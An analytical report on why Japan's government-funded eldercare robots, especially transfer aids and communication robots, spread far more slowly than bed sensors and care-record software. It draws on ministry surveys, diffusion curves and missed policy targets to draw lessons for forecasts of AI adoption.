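# Why eldercare robots stalled in Japan, and what that implies for forecasts of AI adoption

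## Japan's care system and its robot programme

A care robot (*kaigo robotto*) is a device that senses something about a frail person, selects a response and carries it out, to help that person or a care worker. The Japanese government has paid companies to develop such devices since 2013 and has helped nursing homes to buy them since 2015. It has strong motives, because 29.3% of the population was aged 65 or over in 2024, nursing homes cannot find enough staff, and Japan has long been a leading maker of robots. Yet machines that lift, move or talk to residents remain uncommon in daily use, while bed sensors and record-keeping software have spread widely. This contrast is relevant to forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) adoption, which require an estimate of how long new machines take to enter ordinary work.

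### Insurance, fees and staffing

Japan's public long-term care insurance began in 2000 and covers eligible people over 40. The local government assesses how much help an applicant needs, on a scale from 1 (the person can mostly eat and use the toilet alone) to 5 (the person can do neither). The insurance pays care providers a fee for the services they deliver. The government sets these fees, which are the same for every nursing home (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026, *Robots and labor in the service sector*). Homes therefore compete for residents on location, convenience and perceived quality, not on price.

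A home that buys a machine to make getting out of bed safer or gentler cannot charge more for the better service. It also has few empty beds to fill, since occupancy in the main type of home already averages about 97%. The purchase pays for itself only if the machine saves labour, helps the home keep its staff, or qualifies the home for an add-on, an extra insurance payment that the government attaches to a particular practice. The government normally revises the fee schedule every three years, and each time it can decide whether to reward a technology.

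Two types of nursing home dominate. Special nursing homes (*tokuyo*) look after people with heavy care needs, most of whom stay until they die. Geriatric health facilities (*roken*) offer three to six months of rehabilitation, often after a hospital stay. The law requires both to be non-profit.

The law also requires at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. A home with 90 residents therefore needs 30 full-time staff. Each works 40 of the week's 168 hours, so on average about seven are on duty at a time, with fewer at night. Most homes employ more than the minimum. In its policy slides *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), the health ministry (厚生労働省) reports an average of 2.0 residents per staff member in special nursing homes and 2.2 in geriatric health facilities. This suggests that staffing levels depend more on the work itself than on the legal minimum.

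### The shortage of care workers

Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022 (its fiscal year begins in April). In its latest projection, the health ministry estimates that the country will need 2.40 million in fiscal 2026 and 2.72 million in fiscal 2040. The 2040 figure is about 570,000, or roughly a quarter, more than the 2022 workforce.

For this projection, municipalities estimate how much care their residents will use, prefectures convert those estimates into staff numbers, and the ministry adds them up. The 570,000 is the difference between the number of workers needed in the future and the number in 2022, so it would be the actual shortage only if the workforce stayed the same size.

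Older projections show larger gaps, but they don't all use the same method. The industry ministry (経済産業省, 2017) projected a gap of 680,000 workers in 2035, based on a need for 2.95 million and a forecast supply of 2.27 million. In 2023 the ministry put the gap at about 700,000 for 2040. The 2017 method allowed for changes in supply, but the method behind the latest figure of 570,000 does not, so the lower number is poor evidence that the problem has eased.

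Care workers are hard to recruit, with about twice as many job offers per applicant as in the Japanese labour market overall, according to Eggleston and colleagues. Pay is low, averaging 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. The work is also physically painful, and the industry ministry reports that seven in ten care workers have back pain. Lifting people was therefore an obvious first task for robots.

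### What counts as a care robot

The health ministry defines a care robot as any robot technology that directly aids care workers or helps a frail resident become more independent. The industry ministry also requires the device to sense information, make a decision based on it and take a physical action in response. Prefectures apply a similar test when deciding which purchases to subsidise. Gifu prefecture's (岐阜県) definition, *「ロボット技術の介護利用における重点分野」の定義*, covers devices that use sensors to detect their surroundings or their own state, analyse the information and act on it.

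The official list includes monitoring devices, although a sensor under a mattress does nothing beyond sending an alert. *ロボット介護機器の社会実装に向けたエビデンス基盤構築のための調査 調査報告書* (Japan Research Institute, 日本総合研究所, 2025) reproduces the official definition of a monitoring device for nursing homes. The device must watch several residents at once, inform staff in different parts of the building, store data, and work day and night. It must also work without the resident having to press a button or call out, but it does not have to move anything.

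Gifu's rules for free-standing transfer aids (devices that help to move a person, for example from bed to wheelchair) exclude hanging lifts by name. A nursing home that has used such lifts for years may therefore own no "transfer robot", while a home with a few bed sensors counts as a user of care robots. Statistics that combine all the categories don't show how many homes use machines to lift residents.

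Since April 2025 the official list has covered nine fields and 16 items under the broader name "care technology". Most of the products named below are taken from two programme evaluations by the industry ministry, *「ロボット介護機器開発・導入促進事業」研究開発プロジェクト（終了時評価）の概要* (2020) and *ロボット介護機器開発･標準化事業 終了時評価 補足説明資料* (2022). Examples without a maker's name are generic.

| Field | Item | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
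| Transfer | Worn by the carer | Cyberdyne's HAL for the waist, which takes load off the carer's back |
| | Free-standing | Fuji's Hug T1, which supports a resident from the front on the way from bed to wheelchair |
| Mobility | Outdoors | RT.Works' RT.1, a motorised walking cart |
| | Indoors | A compact powered frame for the walk to the toilet |
| | Worn by the user | AssistMotion's curara, robotic clothing that supports walking |
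| Toileting | Waste disposal | TOTO's movable flush toilet for the bedside |
| | Prediction | Triple W's small ultrasound sensor, which predicts bowel movements |
| | Help with movement | Gamakatsu's support arm, which steadies a person sitting down or standing up |
| Monitoring and communication | In care facilities | Nemuri SCAN, a sensor under the mattress that reports sleep and movement |
| | At home | CQ-S Net's Radar Light, a sensor for private homes |
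| | Communication | SoftBank's humanoid robot Pepper, which converses with older people |
| Bathing | | Sekisui Home Techno's Well Lift Carry, a lift for the bath |
| Care-work support | | SCOP Home, an app for keeping care records |
| Functional training | | Software that assesses a resident and plans exercises |
| Meals and nutrition | | Software that tracks how much a resident eats |
| Dementia support | | A device that prompts a person through daily tasks |

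### From robots to care technology, 2012–2025

In July 2012 the cabinet called for robot technology in care as part of its growth strategy and told ministries to choose priority areas within the fiscal year. The health and economy ministries (厚生労働省・経済産業省) set out the programme's first list that November in *ロボット技術の介護利用における重点分野* (2012). They chose areas where surveys showed demand, where many people might use a device and where robot technology made sense, and they left out anything better developed as a medical device. The list had five items: worn transfer aids, free-standing transfer aids, outdoor walking aids, toilets, and monitoring in care facilities. Eggleston and colleagues date the choice of areas to April 2013, but that is when the grants began.

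In June 2013 the cabinet announced a five-year plan to develop care robots. The plan promised cheap, convenient devices and a development process run as a contest (quoted in Ishida (石田), 2017, *我が国のロボット介護機器に関する施策について*). The industry ministry took charge of development, while the health ministry took charge of trials in nursing homes and of getting the devices into use. The two ministries still divide the work this way.

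The industry ministry thought companies stayed away because they could not see a market, devices for frail people need special care in design, and users' views rarely reached engineers. It planned to start from needs, push prices down and then support purchases in volume. Companies competed for grants, and expert reviewers examined working prototypes at the end of each year and cut the field from 50 companies to 21 in February 2015 and from 29 to seven a year later. The Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development (AMED), a public funding body, ran the grants from fiscal 2015.

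In February 2014 the ministries added indoor mobility, home monitoring and bathing to the programme's list (*「ロボット技術の介護利用における重点分野」を改訂しました*). A further revision in October 2017, *ロボット技術の介護利用における重点分野* (2017), brought the total to 13 items by adding wearable mobility aids, toileting prediction, help with movement in the toilet, communication devices and care-work support. The care-work support category extended the programme, which had begun with lifting and walking, to record-keeping systems.

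In 2015 the central government began giving each prefecture money to improve care services, which could be used to subsidise robot purchases. Some prefectures offered these subsidies at once and others did not. Those that did usually capped the number of robots they would support each year and served applicants first come, first served. The industry ministry counts 133 subsidised devices in fiscal 2015 and 3,169 planned for fiscal 2019. Provision is still uneven. In July 2025 the Association for Technical Aids (テクノエイド協会) listed 69 local schemes in *令和７年度 介護テクノロジー等の導入に係る助成制度 一覧* (2025), with four each in Hokkaido, Iwate and Kanagawa and none in Aichi, Mie or Kochi.

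In 2018 the government first allowed monitoring devices to count towards an existing add-on for night staffing in the fee schedule. The 2024 revision created the productivity add-on, a monthly payment for facilities that use monitoring or related technology and report results. It also required residential facilities to set up a committee on staff workload, safety and quality of care within three years, and let some technology-using homes of one type run with slightly fewer staff.

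In June 2024 the two ministries dropped the word "robot" from the name of the list. They explained in *ロボット技術の介護利用における重点分野の改訂について* (2024) that the use of data had advanced and that care faced new social problems. They also wanted devices useful in people's homes as well as in residential facilities. The revised list took effect in April 2025 and added functional training, nutrition and dementia support.

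By 2018, new development grants were already going mostly to devices that handle information. In the first development programme, which ran from fiscal 2013 to 2017, the ministry made 144 yearly awards, counting a project again each year it continued. Of these, 51 went to monitoring and 26 to transfer aids. The second programme, from fiscal 2018 to 2020, backed 19 projects, and the industry ministry's list of them includes six communication devices, five care-work support systems and no transfer aids. This does not show that the government had rejected lifting machines, because the second programme existed largely to develop the items added in 2017, and it separately paid for trials of transfer aids already on sale.

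### What the government spent

Development grants and purchase subsidies come from different budgets, and the records differ greatly in quality.

| Purpose | Fiscal years | Amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 2013–17 | ¥11.1 billion (budget) | Grants to companies, and work on safety and performance standards |
| Development | 2018–20 | ¥2.824 billion (spent) | ¥1.732 billion in grants to companies; the rest for standards and trials |
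| Development | 2021–24 | No total in the two programme evaluations | A further AMED programme |
| Evidence and development | 2025 | Part of a ¥2.4 billion request | First year of a six-year programme |
| Purchase | 2015–25 | No separate total | Subsidies through prefectural funds |
| Purchase | 2026 | Part of ¥8.6 billion | Subsidies through the same funds |
| Purchase and management | 2025 supplementary budget | ¥22 billion | Technology purchases, cooperation between providers, and management support |

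Development funding in the first two rows totals about ¥13.9 billion over eight years, or about $140 million at the rate of 100 yen to the dollar that Eggleston and colleagues use. This total is approximate because it mixes a budget with actual spending, and it is a minimum for the whole period since 2013. The 2025 row comes from the industry ministry's plan for the new programme, *新規研究開発事業に係る事前評価書*, which gives only the larger budget line that includes the programme. The health ministry also funds development. The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget included ¥560 million for test sites, help for start-ups and support for prefectural advice centres, according to the ministry's slides *テクノロジー等を活用した介護現場における生産性向上の重要性とその施策について* (2026).

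There is no way to calculate a comparable total for purchases, because the health ministry publishes the size of the fund for care workers but not how much of it prefectures spend on technology subsidies. The ministry does publish the number of recipients. Between fiscal 2019 and 2023, the fund supported about 10,100 facilities under its care-robot scheme and about 13,600 under a parallel scheme for information technology, though some facilities were probably counted more than once. The information technology scheme grew from 195 recipients in 2019 to 5,371 in 2021, when it had nearly twice as many as the robot scheme.

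The ¥22 billion in the 2025 supplementary budget is larger than all the development money in the first two rows, but it is a poor measure of support for robots in the everyday sense. Part of it pays for joint recruitment and management advice. The health ministry says it will concentrate the technology money on monitoring devices, care-record software and headsets for staff, because trials have confirmed that these save working time. The documented development spending was modest for a national programme, and much of the later purchase money went to sensors and software, so the common picture of Japan pouring money into robot carers needs correcting.

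### Diffusion and two kinds of forecast

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through its possible users over time. A single percentage can combine different stages of diffusion. A facility has adopted a kind of device once it has acquired at least one. Routine use means staff work with the device on most days, and abandonment means the facility owns it but no longer uses it.

A capability forecast predicts when a system will be able to do a task, for example, "By 2030 a machine will safely move a frail adult from bed to wheelchair with one carer present." A deployment forecast predicts when, and how widely, people will use a system for the task, for example, "By 2030 half of Japan's special nursing homes will move residents this way on most days." The first could come true in one well-equipped test room, but the second also depends on whether thousands of homes can pay for the machine,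 find space for it and persuade their staff to use it during a busy shift.

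## How many facilities adopted which machines

Most Japanese statistics on care robots measure adoption by ownership, because ownership is easy to count. Some facilities no longer use the device they bought, others use it only occasionally, and some that use it on most days have changed nothing else about the work. For machines that help to lift people, the number of facilities falls a lot between buying the device and changing the work around it.

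### What residential facilities own

The most detailed figures come from a survey that the health ministry (厚生労働省) ran between September and November 2025. The ministry sent it to 19,606 care providers in 22 types of insured service, from home-visit nursing to special nursing homes, and 6,875 (35.1%) replied. The ministry chose 13,113 of these providers mostly at random within each type of service, then added 6,493 that already received insurance add-ons linked to technology, to have enough of them to study.

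The added providers own more devices than usual. About 63% of those that replied had monitoring devices, compared with 47% of the residential facilities in the random sample. The ministry therefore excluded the added providers from its adoption rates but included them when it reported whether owners still used their devices. The adoption rates in this table cover 2,565 residential and short-stay facilities, and the other two columns cover every owner in the survey.

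| Device | Facilities that have acquired it | Owners that no longer use it | Owners that first acquired it in 2021–25* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care-work support (mainly record software) | 56.4% | 0.3% | 46% |
| Monitoring devices | 47.2% | 1.8% | 63% |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 2.7% | 37% |
| Intercoms and similar tools for staff | 22.3% | 4.7% | 77% |
| Transfer aids | 15.8% | 18.7% | 55% |
| Meals and nutrition | 9.6% | 1.6% | 36% |
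| Functional training | 6.1% | 3.5% | 48% |
| Mobility aids | 4.4% | 11.8% | 58% |
| Communication robots | 2.9% | 18.8% | 77% |
| Toileting aids | 2.2% | 12.8% | 82% |
| Wearable health sensors | 2.1% | 7.9% | 70% |
| Dementia support | 1.3% | 4.6% | 38% |

*Of the owners that gave a year.

The adoption rates are unweighted averages of the replies, which don't reflect the mix of facilities in Japan. Group homes for people with dementia make up about a quarter of the country's residential services but only 7% of the residential replies. Only 60% of them have at least one item in the table, compared with 90.5% of special nursing homes. Reweighting the replies to match the actual number of facilities of each type lowers the share with at least one item from 76% to 73%, so the overall distortion is small, although it could be larger for a single device.

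The way facilities had to reply may matter more. Respondents logged in to a website, downloaded an Excel form, filled it in and uploaded it. Facilities uncomfortable with software were probably less likely to finish, in which case the true adoption rates are somewhat lower than those in the table, especially for software.

The ministry's category of transfer aids is also broader than the official definition of a care robot. Of the 903 owners, 61.2% had a hanging lift, a kind of hoist that Gifu prefecture excludes from its robot subsidies, and 21.3% had an assist suit (some had both). Most of these suits have no motor and support the back with springs, rubber or similar materials. Only 45 of the 903 owners reported a powered suit. If the proportion is the same among residential facilities that own transfer aids, about 0.8% of all residential facilities have a powered suit, even though the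 government put worn transfer aids on its first list of priorities in 2012.

The 26.2% figure for bathing aids has a similar problem, because the category must include conventional mechanical baths and lifts. Of the owners that gave a year, 152 had acquired their first bathing aid by 2005, long before the robot programme began. The figure therefore does not measure the programme's success.

In its summary, the ministry compares two of the rates with those for fiscal 2022. Monitoring devices rose from 30.0% to 47.2% of residential facilities. Care-work support software apparently rose from 10.2% to 56.4%, but that jump cannot be a real change in ownership. More than half of the owners that gave a year had acquired the software by 2020, which implies that around 30% of residential facilities already had it then. Even if every owner that gave no year bought it after 2020, about 25% of facilities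 would have had it by that year. Facilities probably had different products in mind in the two surveys. In 2025, 89% of the software's owners reported having an integrated care-record system, which many homes used well before anyone classed such systems with robots.

### From owning to daily use

Nearly a fifth of the facilities that acquired a transfer aid have abandoned it, about ten times the rate for monitoring devices. The age of the devices explains little of this gap. Newer devices have had less time to be abandoned, but monitoring devices are only slightly newer on average than transfer aids. Communication robots are newer than either, and facilities have abandoned them just as often as transfer aids. Bathing aids are much older, and almost all of the facilities that acquired them still use them.

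The ministry asked facilities why they had stopped using devices. For transfer aids, toileting aids and communication robots, the most common answer was that the expected benefit had not appeared. For monitoring devices, bathing aids and mobility aids, it was that the intended resident was no longer there. This is a different kind of failure, because the device may have worked well for that resident and could be useful again with the next one.

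The answers to a separate question, about monitoring devices that stood idle in the past week, are best ignored. Of 406 facilities, 403 apparently answered that staff had refused to use the devices, but 392 of those 403 left the answer blank when the ministry asked why. A fault in the form is much more likely than near-unanimous refusal, since 98% of owners still use the devices.

The ministry also asked facilities that still used a device how often they did so. For monitoring devices, 90.8% answered "almost every day". For transfer and mobility aids, which the ministry combined in this question, the figure was 81.7%. These answers make it possible to estimate routine use:

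| Share of residential facilities | Transfer aids | Monitoring devices |
|---|---|---|
| Have acquired one | 15.8% | 47.2% |
| Still use it | 15.8% × 79.7% = 12.6% | 47.2% × 97.7% = 46.1% |
| Use it almost every day | 12.6% × 81.7% = 10.3% | 46.1% × 90.8% = 41.9% |

The 10.3% for transfer aids is uncertain because the 81.7% rests on only 126 replies, although 720 facilities in the survey still used a transfer aid. The 126 seem to be facilities that use both a transfer aid and a mobility aid, and such enthusiastic users are probably more likely than others to use their devices every day. The result would be 6.3% if only half of all current users did so, and 12.6%, the maximum for this sample, if all of them did.

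A home with one device also counts the same as a home with 50 in these percentages. Facilities with monitoring devices have 30 on average, while those with transfer aids have three. Only a third of the facilities with monitoring devices have enough to cover every resident. They make up about 16% of all residential facilities, which is roughly the share that have any transfer aids.

Insurance claims, which do not depend on who answers a questionnaire, also suggest full coverage is rare. In August 2025, 31.9% of special nursing homes claimed the lower tier of the productivity add-on and 2.8% claimed the upper tier, according to the ministry. Among survey respondents on the lower tier, 61.6% said buying monitoring devices for every resident was an obstacle to moving to the upper tier.

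Changes to the work are harder to compare across devices, because the ministry asked different questions about each one. A quarter of the facilities that use monitoring devices had not changed their night rounds. Among the 126 users of transfer and mobility aids, 80% agreed at least somewhat that one worker could now give help that used to take more than one. This suggests that a transfer aid can change the work considerably in the few places that keep it. But the answers come from facilities that were still using the devices, and nobody timed the work to check them.

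### A second survey with different results

The Care Work Foundation, a public body, asks care employers directly about daily use in its annual survey. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026), an article on a French news site, gives the main results for 8,955 facilities surveyed on 1 October 2025. Among residential facilities, 66.7% used a bed sensor every day and 9.1% used a transfer aid. Across all types of service, 1.0% used a robot that talks with residents.

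The 9.1% is close to the 10.3% calculated from the ministry's data, but the same calculation for monitoring devices gives 41.9%, far below the foundation's 66.7%. The foundation found more facilities using a bed sensor every day than the ministry found owning any monitoring device. The two surveys must differ in which facilities they cover, in what counts as a device, or in both, so the similarity between 9.1% and 10.3% does not confirm either figure.

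Coverage could explain much of the gap. The ministry's residential group includes dementia group homes and small centres that combine day care with overnight stays, and these own much less technology than large nursing homes. If the foundation's residential group consists mainly of large nursing homes, its figures for both sensors and transfer aids should be higher. The transfer aid figures may match closely because the foundation's respondents left out hanging lifts, which the ministry counts, and this offset the difference in coverage. Respondents may also have taken "bed sensor" to include simple alarms that sound when someone gets up, which a facility might not report to the ministry as monitoring devices.

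Reported adoption of care technology can vary widely depending on which technologies are counted, as a regional survey shows. In October and November 2025, Fukuoka prefecture (福岡県) contacted all 8,193 care providers in its area and received 1,386 replies. Of these, 27.6% said they had care robots or were partway through introducing them. The share with either care robots or information technology was 73.8%.

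In both national surveys, despite their differences, about one residential facility in ten used transfer aids daily, and at least four times as many used monitoring devices. That ratio is better established than the level of use for either kind of device. The figures for communication robots are also reasonably consistent. In the ministry's random sample of all services, 2.1% had acquired one. If they abandoned these robots at the survey's average rate, about 1.7% would still be using one, which makes the foundation's figure of 1.0% for daily use plausible.

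### How fast each device spread

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped path, slowly among the first few users, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer non-users remain. The logistic curve is the simplest formula for such a path. If $p$ is the share of facilities that own a device, $t$ the year, $t_0$ the year in which half of them own it, and $r$ the speed of diffusion, then

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

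On this curve the odds of ownership, $p/(1-p)$, grow at a constant rate $r$. Two observations are enough to calculate it:

$$r = \frac{\ln(\text{later odds}) - \ln(\text{earlier odds})}{\text{years between them}}$$

Surveys from different years are a poor basis for this calculation, as the supposed jump in care-record software shows. But in 2025 the ministry also asked owners when they had first installed each kind of device, so a single survey can supply the whole series. Of the owners that gave a year, 12.0% of those with monitoring devices already had one by the end of 2015, and 37.4% did by the end of 2020. For transfer aids the shares were 12.5% and 45.2%. Multiplying them by the 2025 adoption rates gives an approximate history:

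| | End of 2015 | End of 2020 | Autumn 2025 | Speed $r$, 2015–20 | Speed $r$, 2020–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring devices | 5.6% | 17.7% | 47.2% | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Transfer aids | 2.0% | 7.1% | 15.8% | 0.27 | 0.18 |

For monitoring devices after 2020, for example, the odds of adoption rose from 0.177/0.823 = 0.215 to 0.472/0.528 = 0.894. The natural log of the odds therefore rose by 1.43 over five years, or 0.29 per year.

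The installation years come from all owners in the survey, including day centres and the extra facilities with add-ons, but the 2025 rates come from residential facilities in the random sample. The curve puts monitoring devices at about 28% at the end of 2022, close to the 30.0% the ministry found in its fiscal 2022 survey, so the reconstruction is probably not far off for monitoring. No similar check is available for transfer aids.

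On the curve, about 9% of residential facilities had monitoring devices at the end of 2017 and about 3% had transfer aids. From then until autumn 2025, the average speeds were 0.27 for monitoring and 0.21 for transfer aids. The two spread at about the same speed until 2020, but then monitoring sped up a little and transfer aids slowed. After 2020, the odds that a facility owned a monitoring device doubled every 2.4 years, and the odds that it owned a transfer aid doubled every 3.9 years.

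Missing dates don't change this conclusion. About 12% of monitoring owners and 14% of transfer owners gave no year. The case most favourable to transfer aids is that all the undated monitoring devices arrived before 2021 and all the undated transfer aids arrived later. Even then, monitoring would have spread faster after 2020, at 0.24 against 0.21.

If the recent trend continued, more than half of residential facilities would have monitoring devices in 2026 and transfer aids in about 2035. The second date is unreliable because the formula assumes that every facility will eventually own the device, and some never will. Among facilities of all types without a transfer aid, 43.8% said they did not intend to get one, and another 22.4% said their kind of service had no use for it.

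If we assume that at most 30% of residential facilities will ever adopt transfer aids, their recent adoption speed rises from 0.18 to 0.25, close to that of monitoring. Transfer aids would then be spreading at an ordinary pace towards a low limit, and half of facilities would never own one. Three data points cannot distinguish slow diffusion from a low ceiling. A forecaster who fits a curve to early adoption data has to decide how many facilities could ever use the device, and that judgement can affect the forecast more than the measured speed does.

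### The reasons facilities give

The ministry asked facilities that owned none of the listed technologies why they had none. The 1,292 respondents came from all types of service and could choose more than one reason.

| Reason for having no care technology | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The purchase cost is a burden | 67.9% |
| The running cost is a burden | 48.8% |
| It would require training and changes to the work | 36.1% |
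| It is hard to choose a device that suits the facility's problems | 32.1% |
| Space, preparation, checks and upkeep look like a lot of trouble | 30.0% |
| The facility sees no problem or need that calls for it | 29.3% |
| No available device reflects how the work is really done | 27.9% |
| There is too little data on the benefits to decide | 24.2% |
| The facility worries about the safety of residents or staff | 15.6% |
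| There is reluctance to introduce or use it | 8.0% |

Cost clearly comes first, and the list is good evidence of what managers see as obstacles. It is much weaker evidence of why transfer aids lag behind sensors, because the ministry asked about obstacles only at facilities that had none of the listed technologies. A home with 50 bed sensors and no transfer aid was not asked. Many of the respondents were home-visit services and day centres, which would have little use for some of the devices.

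Facilities complained about price whether or not they had bought the technology. Among users of monitoring devices, 59.4% named the high purchase cost as a problem. Among the 126 users of transfer and mobility aids, 69.0% did, slightly more than among facilities with no technology. These users bought anyway, presumably because they expected enough benefit or had help paying. Whether a price is too high depends on the benefit, so the same price can be too high for a machine that staff use twice a week and acceptable for one they use all night.

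Two-thirds of the facilities without care technology had never applied for a subsidy to introduce it. When the ministry asked these 870 facilities why, 49.4% said there was no care technology they wanted to introduce, and only 11.0% said the subsidy was too small. For many of them, a larger subsidy would not be enough unless the devices also became more useful.

The low figure for reluctance should also be read with caution, because it comes from facilities that have not yet asked anyone to work with a machine. Of the 126 users of transfer and mobility aids, 19.8% reported having met reluctance, compared with 5.5% of monitoring users. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that objections to physical machines often appear only after the machine arrives. The list also shows how many facilities mentioned each reason, but not how much the reason mattered to them. A safety worry that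 only one facility in six mentions can still be decisive for that facility.

### What stalled and what did not

Facilities are still buying transfer aids. In the ministry's sample, 254 owners installed their first one between 2016 and 2020, and 425 did so between 2021 and 2025. But after 12 years of public support, the spread of these aids into routine work has stalled. Only about one in ten residential facilities uses one on most days. Many of those use an ordinary hoist, and powered suits have hardly spread.

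Toileting aids and communication robots are even rarer, but most of their owners bought them after 2020, so low adoption alone does not prove that they have failed. The outlook for communication robots is still poor, because nearly a fifth of owners have already abandoned them and 53.7% of facilities without one do not intend to get one, compared with 31.4% for monitoring devices. In the full sample of 6,875 replies, 2.8% of facilities had communication robots and 7.3% had quick-drying hairdryers.

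Monitoring devices, record software and bathing aids did not stall. Among users of bathing aids, 77.5% operate them almost every day. Nursing homes therefore do accept some machines that handle the body, although many bathing aids are older and simpler than the devices the robot programme set out to create. By autumn 2025, 8.4% of the full sample had adopted generative AI tools, such as software that writes up minutes, compared with 13.1% for transfer aids, which had been available for decades longer.

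Facilities can also move much faster than any of these figures suggest. Since 2023 a national online system has let care managers and service providers exchange care plans that they used to send by fax, post or hand. Only 5.3% of eligible providers had joined by the end of May 2025, according to the health ministry. The government then removed the fee, but by November the share had risen to only 9.3%. In December the ministry announced a subsidy for pay rises that required providers to join. Membership rose from 10.2% at the end of that month to 53.1% at the end of July 2026, with the odds of membership doubling about every two months. The ministry counts valid licences, so these figures measure ownership rather than routine use. The fee revision of June 2026 also requires evidence that providers have exchanged data through the system.

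## What was forecast for care robots and what happened

Since 2010 Japanese ministries have published many figures for the future of care robots, and most of those whose dates have passed were too high. But most of the figures were targets rather than forecasts. A target states what an organisation wants to happen, not necessarily what it expects, and often helps it win a budget, so a missed target is weaker evidence of bad judgement than a wrong forecast.

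| Plan | Type | Figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 market projection | Forecast | Care-robot sales of ¥16.7 billion in 2015 and ¥404.3 billion in 2035 | 2015 probably much lower; 2035 still open |
| Development programme, 2013–17 | Target | 50 products on sale by March 2018 | 28, and four more later |
| | Target | 10 machines installed | More than 9,400 by March 2019 |
| | Target | 144 field trials | 76 |
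| Robot Strategy, 2015 | Target | Care-robot sales of ¥50 billion in 2020 | Probably far lower |
| | Target | 80% of people willing to use a care robot when caring for someone (from 59.8%) | Unknown |
| | Target | 80% willing to have one used in their own care (from 65.1%) | Unknown |
| | Target | No more lifting or similar work with a high risk of back pain | Missed |
| Development programme, 2018–20 | Target | Seven products on sale by March 2021 | Two |
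| | Target | Three companies certified under the robot safety standard ISO 13482 | None |

### The market projection of 2010

The industry ministry's 2010 projection is the only clear forecast in the table. The analysts looked for existing industrial products similar to service robots in price and use, and modelled how those products had spread, replaced older ones and become cheaper. They then used logistic curves to estimate future sales of service robots, including care robots.

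The 2015 projection can't be checked exactly, because it may have covered products outside the ministries' list of care robots, which they did not define until 2012. But it was probably much too high. Only 13 of the 32 products from the first development programme were on sale by the end of 2015, and prefectures subsidised 133 devices that fiscal year. The 2035 projection requires sales to grow by an average of 17% a year for 20 years. At ¥1 million per machine, that would mean selling about 400,000 machines in 2035 alone.

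The model's weak point is its reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Starting from the record of real products was sensible, but the model was based partly on how products had spread among households. A nursing home has to fit a machine into the work of a whole team, while a household can buy an appliance without asking anyone else to work differently.

Other publications argued from need. The Development Bank of Japan (DBJ 2014) printed market projections up to 2035 near a chart showing the number of working-age people per older person falling from 2.8 in 2008 to 1.2 in 2050. In 2018 the industry ministry still introduced its care-robot policy with a projected shortage of 680,000 workers. A shortage gives care homes a reason to want machines that save labour, but it doesn't show that the machines on sale save any.

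### The targets of the 2015 Robot Strategy

The Robot Strategy was a five-year government plan for robots of all kinds, with 2020 as its target year. The government published it on 23 January 2015 and adopted it on 10 February, according to NLI Research Institute (2015). The industry ministry (経済産業省) then included the strategy's ¥50 billion sales figure in a budget document for fiscal 2016, as a goal that the ministry's development programme should help reach by fiscal 2020.

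The ¥50 billion was therefore a target that helped to justify public spending. It still implied a prediction, because using a market target to justify spending suggests that the target is achievable. But when the ministry evaluated the programme in 2020, it measured outcomes by products and machines, not sales.

By March 2019 care and medical facilities had installed about 9,400 machines from the programme. Assuming an average price of ¥1 million, these were worth roughly ¥9.4 billion over more than four years, while the target was ¥50 billion in a single year. Other makers would have had to sell many times as much to meet the target.

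In a fiscal 2020 study, a research institute for the machinery industry (機械振興協会経済研究所) found that the market for service robots was forming very slowly. It said companies had shown many prototypes, but no large market had followed outside a few fields, and many of the businesses had closed.

The two targets for public opinion assumed that robots would spread once people accepted them. But stated willingness was a poor guide to purchases, because agreeing in a poll is easy and does not commit anyone to a particular machine. Most respondents were already in favour when the strategy appeared, yet ten years later only about 16% of residential facilities owned any kind of transfer aid.

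The target of zero high-risk lifting is the easiest to judge, even without an exact definition of "high risk". Five years after the deadline, only about one in ten residential facilities used a transfer aid on most days.

### How the development programmes scored themselves

The development programmes' targets are fairer to judge, because the industry ministry chose both the projects and the measures. For the 2013–17 programme, the ministry reports 32 products against a planned 50. Of the 32, 16 were original products that went on sale by the deadline, 13 were variants of other products or test sales, and three went on sale late.

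The outside experts who reviewed the programme thought a target of 50 products was more than enough, since two for each of the 13 items on the official list would make only 26. That is reasonable, but a total doesn't show how the products were spread across the items. The ministry had funded eight projects for indoor walking aids, and none led to a product.

The number of installed machines was 940 times the target of ten, but that target makes little sense, because nobody would spend billions of yen to place ten machines. The original plan may have meant ten types of machine. The Mitsubishi Research Institute (三菱総合研究所), a consultancy that reviewed the programmes in 2020 for the public body that funds them, scored the same indicator by counting 39 product models, not thousands of machines. Under either reading, the indicator does not measure how many machines were still in use.

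The target for field trials, by contrast, was too high. It was one trial per yearly award, 144 in all, but the programme's rules required only a prototype in a project's first year. Reaching 53% of the target, with 76 trials, was therefore a better result than it appears.

The 2018–20 programme planned for seven products and had two by its deadline. The industry ministry defended this as reasonable progress because a care robot often takes five or six years to develop. The ministry expected nine products by March 2023. If development takes that long, seven products in three years was a poor forecast.

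The missed safety target is more informative because it shows that the ministry misjudged which kind of machine companies would want to make. The ministry had expected them to develop machines that help people move, which the safety standard ISO 13482 covers. But about 80% of the funded projects were for sensors, software and communication devices, which had little need for certification. Certification was achievable, since five products from the programmes already had it by early 2020. The ministry later explained that facilities could easily measure the time saved by monitoring devices and record systems, and that staff found them simple to use.

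### What the companies expected

Companies also risked their own money, because the grants covered only half to two-thirds of a project's costs. The Mitsubishi Research Institute surveyed the companies behind 99 funded projects and received usable answers for 48. The most common reason for entering the field, given for 38 projects, was that the company already had technology it could use. For 26 projects, companies said they expected a future market.

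By then 13 of the 48 projects had a product on sale and 12 had stopped. Companies cited technical problems for seven of the stopped projects, a smaller market than they had assumed for five, and the lack of a profitable way to reach customers for five (they could give several reasons). The sample is small, and companies with failed projects may have been less likely to reply. Still, some companies had clearly counted on the expected market, whether or not officials meant their figures as predictions.

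### The indicators that run to 2040

In December 2023 the government set new indicators for the care sector. The health ministry lists them with goals for 2026, 2029 and, in most cases, 2040. The main ones are:

| Indicator | Start | 2026 | 2029 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers using any care robot or information technology | 29% | 50% | 90% | 90% or more |
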